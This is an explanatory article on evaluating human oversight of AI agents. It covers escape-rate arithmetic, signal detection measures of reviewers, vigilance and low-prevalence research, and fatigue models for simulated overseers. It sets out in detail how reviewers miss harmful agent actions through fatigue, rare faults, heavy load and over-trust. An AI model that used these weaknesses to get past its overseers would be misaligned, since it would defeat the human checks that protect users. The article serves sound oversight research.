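# Testing AI oversight with realistic models of human reviewers

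## Why the reviewer matters to a safety estimate

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Anyone measuring how much it improves safety has to make an assumption about how good the reviewer is.

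A coding agent is an AI model that works through a programming task step by step, acting on a real computer. One simple example is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder. The folder might hold downloaded packages that anyone can fetch again, or a week of work that exists nowhere else, and the command looks much the same either way. The user reads the command, approves or rejects it, and goes back to what they were doing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

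New sessions on several plans now start in a mode where a second model does the routine checking. The program goes back to asking for human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

An evaluation of oversight estimates how many harmful actions would get through if the AI produced them, not how often the AI will produce them. Evaluators take a set of actions, some of which they know to be faulty, pass them through the automated checks and the reviewer, and count the faulty ones that survive. Where only the reviewer can stop a fault, the result depends on the share of faults that reach the reviewer and on the catch rate, which is the share of those faults that the reviewer rejects or reports.

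$$\text{escape rate} = 1 - (\text{share of faults shown to the reviewer} \times \text{catch rate})$$

Suppose an automated filter refers 90 of every 100 harmful commands to a person and lets the other 10 run. If the reviewer catches everything referred, the escape rate is 10%. If the reviewer catches only half, another 45 commands get through and the escape rate rises to 55%, five and a half times as high with the same AI and filter. In this example, improving the weaker reviewer can reduce the escape rate more than improving the filter. A perfect filter would lower it only from 55% to 50%, while raising the reviewer's catch rate to 70% with the original filter would lower it to 37%.

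Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that the field habitually assumes a perfect human who is always available and always reliable. Here, "ideal reviewer" refers to the core of that assumption, a reviewer who catches every fault they are shown. The assumption is convenient but describes people poorly. In a blind trial, Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% for dangerous commands. Human fallibility is also a concern in scalable oversight, the search for methods, often with AI help, that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, conclude from two studies that researchers need to test how well such methods work despite the biases of the people who use them.

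### Ability and the threshold for objecting

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer, because someone who rejects every command catches every fault but is useless. Signal detection theory therefore describes a reviewer with two numbers.

Imagine that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, and that this impression is a point on a line. Sound items vary. Most look harmless and a few look alarming, so their impressions form a bell curve, here with its mean at 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Faulty items form a second bell curve with the same spread and its mean at 2. The curves overlap, which is the whole difficulty: some faulty commands look more routine than some sound ones. The reviewer picks a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. A rejected fault is a hit and an approved fault is a miss. A rejected sound item is a false alarm.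 (An approved sound item goes by the name "correct rejection", because in the theory the observer has rejected the idea that a signal is present. The term confuses nearly everyone who applies it to reviewers.)

With the threshold at 1, the reviewer catches 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 16% of the sound items. At 2, the reviewer catches 50% and wrongly flags 2%. The reviewer misses about three times as many faults at the higher threshold, even though the curves are the same and the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before.

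The distance between the two means is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. The position of the threshold is the criterion, written c. Since nobody can observe impressions directly, researchers work back from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes about −2. Both settings of the threshold give a d′ of 2, but the criterion moves from 0, midway between the curves, to 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to people who check AI-assisted work. It warns that tests of this kind contain few faults, so observed rates of 0% or 100%, which make z infinite, are common. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, which turns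 five hits out of five into 92%.

Suppose instead that a reviewer has lost ability, so that the faulty items' mean is 1 instead of 2. With the threshold at 1, this person also catches 50% of the faulty items, but wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones instead of 2%. Because the two reviewers have the same catch rate, only their false alarms show that the first needs a reason to object sooner, while the second needs training, better information or more time. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same criticism of attention research, where many experiments report only detection. They add that recording false alarms does not help if there are hardly any to begin with, since a rate near zero cannot visibly fall.

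*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the criterion alone, though in AI overseers rather than people. Five language models accepted or rejected recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and the evidence against each error was always visible. The experiment varied how much detail each recommendation included about its own checking. Pooled over the five models, detection stayed above 99% throughout, so a test that counted only caught errors would have shown almost no effect. But in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased.

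Where should the threshold sit? The standard answer, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives, is to object when the impression is more typical of a faulty item than of a sound one by at least this factor:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share of sound items}}{\text{share of faulty items}} \times \frac{\text{stakes on a sound item}}{\text{stakes on a faulty item}}$$

The stakes on an item are the benefit of deciding it correctly plus the harm of deciding it wrongly. Suppose one command in a hundred is faulty and the stakes are the same for faulty and sound commands. The best threshold for the reviewer with a d′ of 2 is then about 3.3, at which the reviewer catches about 10% of faulty commands. If the stakes are 99 times as high for a faulty command as for a sound one, the best threshold returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%.

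An alert, careful reviewer may still approve nearly everything, because faults are rare and the reviewer may feel the nuisance of interruptions more than the harm of a missed fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution* therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. If half the items in an experiment are faulty, participants who notice have good reason to object more readily than they would at work, so the measured catch rate will overstate the share of faults they would catch there.

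### Four ways a reviewer gets worse

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when agents act faster than people can review, reviewers come to over-trust the output, approve by reflex, disengage, and eventually lose the skills the job requires. For modelling, it helps to sort these problems by what they change.

Fatigue builds up over a long run of reviewing and recedes with rest. It could lower sensitivity, because a tired person takes in less of what is on the screen, or it could shift the criterion toward approval, because objecting takes effort. Psychologists have long studied a similar effect called the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare targets the longer they spend on a monitoring task. They still dispute how much of it comes from lower sensitivity and how much from a shift in criterion.

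A hurried reviewer spends less time on each item. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that signal detection theory gives response time no clear interpretation, so anyone modeling a hurried reviewer has to add time as a separate variable and specify how sensitivity depends on it. One simple choice is to treat every minute of reading as an independent and equally informative look. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the time, so a reviewer who gets a quarter of the time has half the d′. With the threshold midway between the curves, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the catch rate from 84% to 69% and raises false alarms from 16% to 31%. In real reading, some minutes are more informative than others, since the decisive line may be the last one.

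Deskilling is losing the ability to judge work because a machine now does that work. It lowers a reviewer's sensitivity over months or years, and a night's sleep does not restore it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents preserve their staff's domain skill. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight.

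Over-trust shifts the criterion. The reviewer demands more evidence before objecting, either because the machine is usually right or simply because it is a machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Over-trust can also reduce the time spent on review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes human reviewers of AI-written code whose approvals rose while their inline comments fell by 28%. If they had only learned that the agent was reliable, the argument goes, they would have approved more but inspected as closely as before. The drop in commenting looks more like habit, although some of it may be a sensible way to save effort. If reviewers do read less, two effects that are separate in theory occur together: sensitivity falls and the criterion shifts toward approval.

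### Stand-ins for the reviewer

A researcher can hire people or simulate them to find out how these weaknesses affect an escape rate. People are expensive, and an evaluation may require the same reviewer thousands of times under slightly different conditions. Researchers use three kinds of simulated overseer.

The reviewer model that needs the fewest resources is a formula that gives the chance of a correct decision, usually as a function of workload. Turan models a reviewer whose accuracy is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews and then declines steadily to a floor. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a curve with a warm-up phase before the decline. Formulas are transparent and fast, but the curve the modeller chooses shapes the result, so it needs support from measurements of people.

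A program with chosen flaws can stand in for a human reviewer by performing some checks and skipping others. In *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, each overseer is a short Python function that scores clues in a simplified word game. The flawless version compares a clue with all six good words and all four bad ones. A "lazy" version skips two of the good words, a "negligent" version skips two of the bad ones, and a "biased" version gives some bad words too little weight. These overseers err on particular items for a known reason, whereas a formula errs at random at a set rate. Researchers can therefore study which kind of AI assistance makes up for which flaw. Whether people are negligent in a similar way is a separate question.

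The remaining option is a language model told to act as a person. It can read a real command or plan and give reasons, which neither a formula nor a short program can do. Turan used three such personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) to label 125 agent actions by risk, and they agreed only moderately. But a model that sounds like a person may not make the same mistakes as a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulated users more uniform, more cooperative and slower to push back when something went wrong. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often applied security rules too zealously or behaved in idealised ways. A simulated overseer that did the same would in effect be the ideal reviewer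 it was meant to replace. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tries to correct the problem by building a calibrated simulated operator from the records of 79 sessions, in which nineteen people played an operator who answers an agent's questions and accepts or rejects its plans.

### A changed number or a changed decision

Modelling reviewers realistically takes effort, and a lower catch rate always raises the estimated escape rate. The important question is when replacing the ideal reviewer with a realistic one changes a decision and not just the estimate.

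Suppose protocol A shows the reviewer 95% of faults and protocol B shows 80%. With an ideal reviewer, the escape rates are 5% and 20%. With a reviewer who catches half of the faults they see under either protocol, the rates rise to 52.5% and 60%. Both are far worse, but A still has the lower rate, and the escape-rate formula gives the same ranking for any catch rate above zero that the two protocols share. Someone who only has to choose between A and B can therefore assume an ideal reviewer.

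Assuming an ideal reviewer can still lead to the wrong decision in two situations. First, the decision may depend on an absolute limit. If the rule is to deploy only when fewer than 15% of faults escape, A passes with an ideal reviewer but fails once the catch rate drops below about 89%. Second, the protocol may itself affect the reviewer. If A gets 95% of faults to its reviewer by asking about far more commands, the volume might lower the catch rate to 50% while B's less busy reviewer manages 75%. A would then let through 52.5% of faults and B only 40%, which reverses their order. Turan argues for this possibility with two imagined guards for a coding agent, one of which escalates five actions a day to a human for a decision and the other five hundred.

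Both outcomes appear in *READY or Not*, an evaluation by the company Scale AI (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Its rule accepts an agent's answer when the agent's stated confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a clinician. No clinician took part. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer, then repeated the analysis with values from 80% to 100%. Assuming 90% meant that no rule they evaluated could make the combined system more than 90% reliable, however good the agent.

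They then looked for the rule that would reach 76% reliability with the least review. For Anthropic's Opus 5 model, assuming a clinician who is right 80% of the time instead of a perfect one raised the share of cases needing review from 10.4% to 22.4%. The model qualified under every assumption, so only the amount of review changed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the share rose from 36.3% to 100%. It still formally qualified, because a clinician who is right 80% of the time meets a 76% target alone, but the agent no longer decided any cases. GLM-5.2 failed at every assumed clinician accuracy of 85% or higher but qualified at 80%. The lower assumed accuracy forced a stricter confidence threshold, which raised review from 10.9% to 37.6% of cases, and the answers that still went unreviewed were reliable enough for the model to pass on new cases.

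## Laboratory studies of attention and monitoring

During the Second World War, British airmen over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and his experiments began the study of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

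### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a clock face with no markings and a single black pointer. The pointer moved 0.3 inch along the edge once a second, and occasionally 0.6 inch instead (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). Volunteers pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were twelve of these in 20 minutes, so about one step in a hundred was a target. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

In Mackworth's 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, volunteers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Nearly all of the decline occurred by the second half hour, which the two-hour average of 76% doesn't show. Later experiments found a similar pattern. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the National Academies Press, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes,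 with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also varied the conditions, and Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes completely restored performance. In another condition, volunteers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group watched a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone. They were warned to expect more signals there, but the warning had no effect. Because the telephone call both interrupted and encouraged the volunteers, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

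Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that detection of static signals declined only slightly during a watch and stopped declining after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He harshly criticized the evidence because most experimenters gave volunteers too little practice and few measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Without that baseline, researchers cannot tell how much a 74% catch rate reflects the watch and how much it reflects the difficulty of the signal.

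### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two 1963 papers that applied signal detection theory to the decrement and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that the response criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not fall, although detections did not decline in their study. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Their volunteers responded about every five seconds, compared with once a minute or less often in Broadbent and Gregory's study.

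To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, he played listeners 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone buried in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell over the session in all four conditions, a sign of a stricter criterion, but sensitivity fell only in the fast task that relied on memory.

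In 1995, See and colleagues challenged this simple rule. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, averaging 0.71 on a standardised scale. They concluded that people become somewhat less able to tell signals from non-signals in a wide variety of monitoring tasks.

That conclusion depends on measuring sensitivity properly, and the shortage of false alarms that Skinner and Giesbrecht warn about can make a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. For example, an observer with a true d′ of 3 might see 100 ordinary events in each half of a session and raise the criterion from 2.5 to 3 for the second half. Hits would fall from 69% to 50%, and the most likely number of false alarms would be zero in both halves. After the usual correction for zero counts, the formula would then give a d′ of 3.1 for the first half and 2.6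 for the second, even though only the criterion changed.

Thomson and colleagues produced this illusion in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Volunteers watched a stream of words and responded to those naming four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers counted all the responses together, both sensitivity and criterion seemed to change. When they compared only the targets with the tempting words, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely.

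The observer may also have stopped looking. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold ignores every fifth item. The catch rate falls from 84% to 67% and false alarms from 16% to 13%. These rates give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35, which wrongly suggests that the reviewer has become less able and more reluctant to object. Researchers can separate such lapses from changes in sensitivity or criterion by varying the strength of the signal, because someone who is not looking misses even obvious signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one study of this kind found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, while later ones found only the last two.

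The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement. Skinner and Giesbrecht want to settle the rest with a task in which most images stay on screen for 800 milliseconds and about a tenth stay for 1,120. Performance drops within three minutes, so an experimenter could repeat the decline many times in one sitting and use instructions or rewards to encourage more false alarms. But the psychologist Harry Jerison argued in the 1970s that people keeping watch naturally make few false alarms, and that a task altered to produce more of them may no longer involve keeping watch.

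### Overload, underload and motivation

According to the overload account, monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. If so, people should find the task demanding, extra memory load should make their performance decline faster, and only real rest should reverse the decline. According to the underload account, monitoring is so dull that attention drifts away. People should then report little effort, and almost any change of activity should help, even a demanding one. According to a motivational account, people could keep up their performance but stop finding it worth the effort. Rewards and feedback should then matter most, and a break should help mainly by renewing their willingness to make the effort.

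Grier et al. (2003) tested whether detection declines because monitoring is dull, using two versions of a task. In the traditional version, volunteers pressed a button for rare signals. The other version was designed to make responding mindless: volunteers pressed for every common event and held back for the rare ones. Detection declined in both, and volunteers reported equally high workload and stress. This counts against the simplest form of the dullness explanation, though not decisively, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull may be exhausting.

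*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) reports an experiment on breaks in which 266 students watched for small ovals that appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of a screen instead of 20. After about two minutes, some students rested for 106 seconds while a message showed how much time was left. Others switched to watching for a letter, and the remaining students continued with the ovals. Sensitivity, measured with A′ (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 with no break. Responses slowed by 18, 33 and 70 milliseconds respectively.

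Switching to another monitoring task barely improved sensitivity, which is evidence against the underload account. The overload account predicted that the letter group would fall between the other two, and its response times did. The sensitivity results need some caution because simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe show that A′, the sensitivity measure, can fall when only the criterion changes. The response times don't have this problem, and they also show an advantage for rest. Someone who spends the morning approving an agent's commands may not get much rest from switching to its emails for an hour.

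Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, report that feedback on both hits and false alarms keeps detection high and false alarms low, and that the benefit can last after the feedback stops. This fits the motivational account, but the overload account can also explain it, because feedback teaches people what a signal looks like.

A less familiar explanation is that some of the decrement comes from learning rather than fatigue or boredom. Experimenters often train volunteers with frequent signals and then test them with rare ones. The volunteers at first expect too many signals and respond too readily, then gradually adjust until they report about as many signals as there are. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, found strong support for this adjustment as a major contributor to the stricter criterion. A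 new reviewer might go through the same adjustment over the first few weeks, and a night's sleep would not undo it.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will be enough, since several processes probably operate together in different proportions. That seems right, so anyone modeling a tired reviewer should not assume that rest fully restores the reviewer's detection rate.

### Rare targets

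If people adjust to how often signals appear, rare faults should be harder to catch even before anyone tires. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun found partial support for this in 1969, when they varied the share of targets in a vigilance task from 2% to 36%. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common.

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and its best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, often before they had searched long enough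 to find one.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, traced the misses to a stricter threshold for reporting a target and found no loss of sensitivity. The shift is partly rational, since the best threshold rises as targets become rarer, although a missed weapon matters far more than a needless bag search. Several attempts to persuade volunteers to use a better threshold failed, but a short burst of trials with many targets and full feedback worked. Volunteers then kept the better threshold for a while, even when targets were rare again.

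Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so replications with professionals matter more. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 new American screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. They also detected rare threats better after a burst of frequent ones than before it. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) inserted 50 cancer cases into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer.

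Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, objected that many of the misses might be slips of the hand, made by people who had got used to pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Slips may well account for a good part of the laboratory figures, but they do not easily explain the hospital result, because a radiologist's report is not a rapid key press.

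### Automation that is usually right

Someone who reviews an AI system's work is usually watching a machine that gets most things right by itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied that situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered by hand and managed fuel while monitoring an automated system that detected and fixed engine malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, they were supposed to notice and step in.

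For some volunteers, the automation handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with variable automation caught about 82% of its failures, while those with constant automation caught about 33%. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers had nothing to do but monitor the engines. They detected failures very well, and it no longer mattered whether the automation was constant or variable.

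The second experiment is more useful for AI oversight. The volunteers were able to see the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped checking a system that had become predictable. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while working on a project is in the same position as the volunteers who had to fly while monitoring the system.

Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour*, objected that missed failures do not prove the participants were complacent. Someone with three tasks has to divide attention among them, and checking a reliable system only occasionally may be the best available policy. Even an ideal division of attention will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people checked less often than the system's reliability and the stakes warranted. This is a fair objection to blaming the participants,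 but an escape rate depends on the 33% figure whether or not their policy was reasonable.

### From the clock to code and logs

These findings are usually applied to new jobs with too little care. Researchers had long called driving a vigilance task. In *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments and checked which ones appeared in studies of driving. On average, the driving tasks clearly shared only 36% of the features, and the published descriptions gave too little information to judge another 46%. Reviewing an AI agent's work can be compared with the classic experiments more roughly, on four features.

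| | Mackworth's clock | Laboratory luggage search | Reading code or an agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | One a second | One picture every few seconds | Irregular, with seconds to hours per item |
| Who sets the pace | The machine | The searcher | The reviewer, under pressure from a queue |
| Target | One known signal | Known kinds of object | Often unknown in advance |
| Cost of a false alarm | A wasted key press | A wrong answer | Delay, extra work and perhaps an argument |

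The clock is a poor guide to how much sensitivity a reviewer loses, because reviewing has a slow event rate. A reviewer compares symbolic material with a standard held in memory, such as what the user asked for. Only three of the 138 conditions in the 1995 analysis combined symbolic material, a remembered standard and a slow pace. They showed an average loss of 0.78, but three conditions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Live monitoring is closer to the laboratory tasks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who sift large numbers of alerts, most of them false, and a person watching an agent's actions scroll past has much the same job.

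Self-pacing lets a code reviewer return to a line after a two-second lapse in attention, whereas a clock watcher may miss a signal for good in that time. It also lets reviewers stop early, as Wolfe's searchers did. Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on the work too. A code reviewer can usually withdraw an approval before anyone merges the change, but a user who approves a shell command may have no such chance because the command runs at once.

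The biggest difference is that a reviewer does not know in advance what an error will look like. Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what a double jump looked like, and they missed it because they were not attending or were not sure enough. A reviewer can read a faulty function with full attention and still not see that it is wrong. Vigilance experiments contain almost no misses of this kind, so they cannot be used to predict how common such misses are in code review. Complexity may also affect how performance changes over time. The National Academies Press chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources, and their performance hardly declined over several hours but was far from perfect throughout. A reviewer of complicated code might likewise show no vigilance decrement and still miss many errors.

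False alarms have worse consequences at work than in any of these experiments. Objecting to a colleague's change or stopping an agent halfway through a job takes time and can be embarrassing, so the pressure toward a strict criterion should be stronger than in the laboratory.

The low-prevalence effect is therefore the most likely to carry over to AI oversight. It comes from people adjusting to rare targets, which can happen without pictures or a fast pace, and it has appeared in trained professionals doing their normal work. The complacency result should carry over wherever reviewers have other tasks and the AI is usually right, although the gap between 33% and 82% comes from one simulation. Rest and feedback will probably help reviewers too. The ten-point fall in the first half hour is the least likely to carry over. It comes from people watching a moving pointer at a pace they could not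 control, so a simulated overseer that copies it would be modelling that task rather than AI review.

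## Mathematical models of a reviewer who tires

Simulating a tired reviewer requires a curve other than Mackworth's. Most of the curves researchers have used are assumptions, but working through them still shows which features of a reviewer would change a decision about oversight, and so which ones researchers should measure.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan's reviewer is the simplest. If the person has a capacity of C reviews, the chance of judging the nth action correctly is

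$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; n - C)\bigr)$$

Every review past C costs two percentage points, and after forty of them the rate stays at 20%.

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 might face a queue of 100 escalated actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through it. The reviewer would catch every dangerous action among the first 25, an average of 59% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the last 35, which is 55.6% overall. With a queue of only 50 actions, the reviewer would catch 87%.

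A filter that halves the reviewer's load but keeps 80% of the dangerous actions lets the other 20% run unreviewed. The system still catches 0.8 × 87% = 69.6% of the dangerous actions, compared with 55.6% when the reviewer sees them all. If the filter kept 64% of them, the system would catch about as many as it does without a filter. A filter that dropped half the queue at random would keep only 50%, and the system would catch fewer.

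The same reasoning gives a rule for a single action. Adding it to a queue in random order creates one more chance of a catch but pushes other actions back to a point where the reviewer is more tired. If r̄(n) is the average catch rate over the whole queue, including the new action, the addition helps when

$$\frac{\text{chance that the added action is dangerous}}{\text{average chance in the existing queue}} > 1 - \frac{r(n)}{\bar r(n)}$$

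With a capacity of 25, the right-hand side is zero for the first 25 actions, 43% at the 50th and 64% at the 100th. It is also zero for a reviewer whose catch rate stays at 30%. Escalating more always helps with such a reviewer, despite the low catch rate, because extra escalations can do harm only when the catch rate falls.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 fit only to be blocked. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score and escalated everything above a threshold. The first analysis used these costs:

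| Label | Let it run | Escalate it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Letting all 125 actions run would cost an average of 14.5 per action, compared with 0.58 for escalating them all. The guard was also poor at telling these actions apart, so the policy with the lowest cost was to escalate almost everything. But the table assumes an ideal reviewer, so it includes no cost for a reviewer's mistakes.

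The second analysis replaced the ideal reviewer with the formula and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard or the reviewer let through. "Dangerous" covers both the approval and the block labels, although a missed block counts ten times as much in the cost table. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. The choice of reviewer model therefore changed the recommended policy as well as the estimate. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% through, against 39% at full escalation. Doubling the capacity and escalating everything thus does slightly better than keeping the original capacity and using the best policy (39% against 42%), which is an argument for hiring a second person before tuning the threshold.

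Turan is clear that none of this is evidence about people. The formula isn't based on measurements of reviewers, and the advantage of escalating less follows from the assumption that they get worse with load. The result also depends on the order of the list. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through it, the formula would let about 52% of them through at full escalation, so the reported 57% suggests that they came rather late.

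Turan says that assuming reviewers start out perfect makes the reported shares of escaped danger lower bounds, since real reviewers err even when fresh. The assumption also increases the gain from the filter described above, because a reviewer who starts out perfect has more accuracy to lose to fatigue. Suppose instead that a fresh reviewer catches 60% and declines at the same rate to the same 20%. The average catch rate is then 33.8% over 100 reviews and 47.6% over 50, and the filter raises the system's total from 33.8% to 38.1%, a gain of 4 points instead of 14.

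For any reviewer whose catch rate falls with load, a heavy review load is itself a weakness in the oversight scheme.

Load can matter even if nobody tires. *Queue & AI* (2026) models tasks that arrive at random and wait for a human team, with errors that escape review coming back later as rework. AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. If review takes 4 minutes, work by hand takes 10 and each escaped error adds 30 minutes of rework, AI helps only if fewer than one error escapes per five tasks. The model also implies that people who are short of attention should not necessarily check more carefully. A drop in the catch rate on a busy day may therefore be a sensible choice by a reviewer who is not tired, in which case rest would not reverse it.

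### Learning when to spare the reviewer

Turan's guard uses the same threshold all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* instead trains a system, FALCON, whose decisions take into account how much work the expert has already done. For each image in a session, FALCON either accepts an AI's classification or hands the image to a simulated expert, whose answer is final. The expert never sees the AI's answer, so automation bias cannot arise in this model.

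The expert's accuracy depends on n, the number of images handed over so far:

$$w(n) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{up to } n_{\text{peak}} \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(n - n_{\text{half}})}} & \text{after } n_{\text{peak}} \end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at w₀ and rises to a peak as the expert warms up. It then falls along an S-shaped curve toward a floor, w_base. The decline is half complete at n_half, and k sets how steep it is. For example, an expert might start at 85%, peak at 95% on the fifth image and then fall toward 65%, with the halfway point at image 40 and k at 0.075. This expert is right about 90% of the time at image 20, 80% at image 40 and 65% at image 100.

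The researchers cite work on skill learning for the warm-up and work on mental workload for the S-shape. They chose the numerical ranges themselves, and each simulated session draws its values from them at random. The floor lies between 60% and 70% for slides of colon tissue and between 30% and 40% for judging the emotion in a photograph. When the expert errs, the simulation picks one of the wrong answers at random, so a tired expert is as likely to fail on an obvious image as on a subtle one. Every image tires the expert equally, and the expert recovers only between sessions.

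FALCON uses reinforcement learning to try different ways of dividing the work and move toward those that produce more correct answers over a whole session. A penalty grows whenever the share of images handed to the expert falls outside a set range. Because the system's input includes the number of past handovers, it can learn that giving the expert an easy image now makes the expert more likely to get a hard one wrong later.

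FALCON's gains in the simulation were modest. The researchers scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every division of labour, from all-human to all-AI. On four image collections, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points more than the best competing method. The researchers also retrained the methods for three patterns of fatigue. FALCON then led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed alert, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Without the retraining, it led by 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points respectively. Most of the benefit of modelling fatigue therefore depends on how much fatigue the modeller assumed.

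### What mammogram readers actually do

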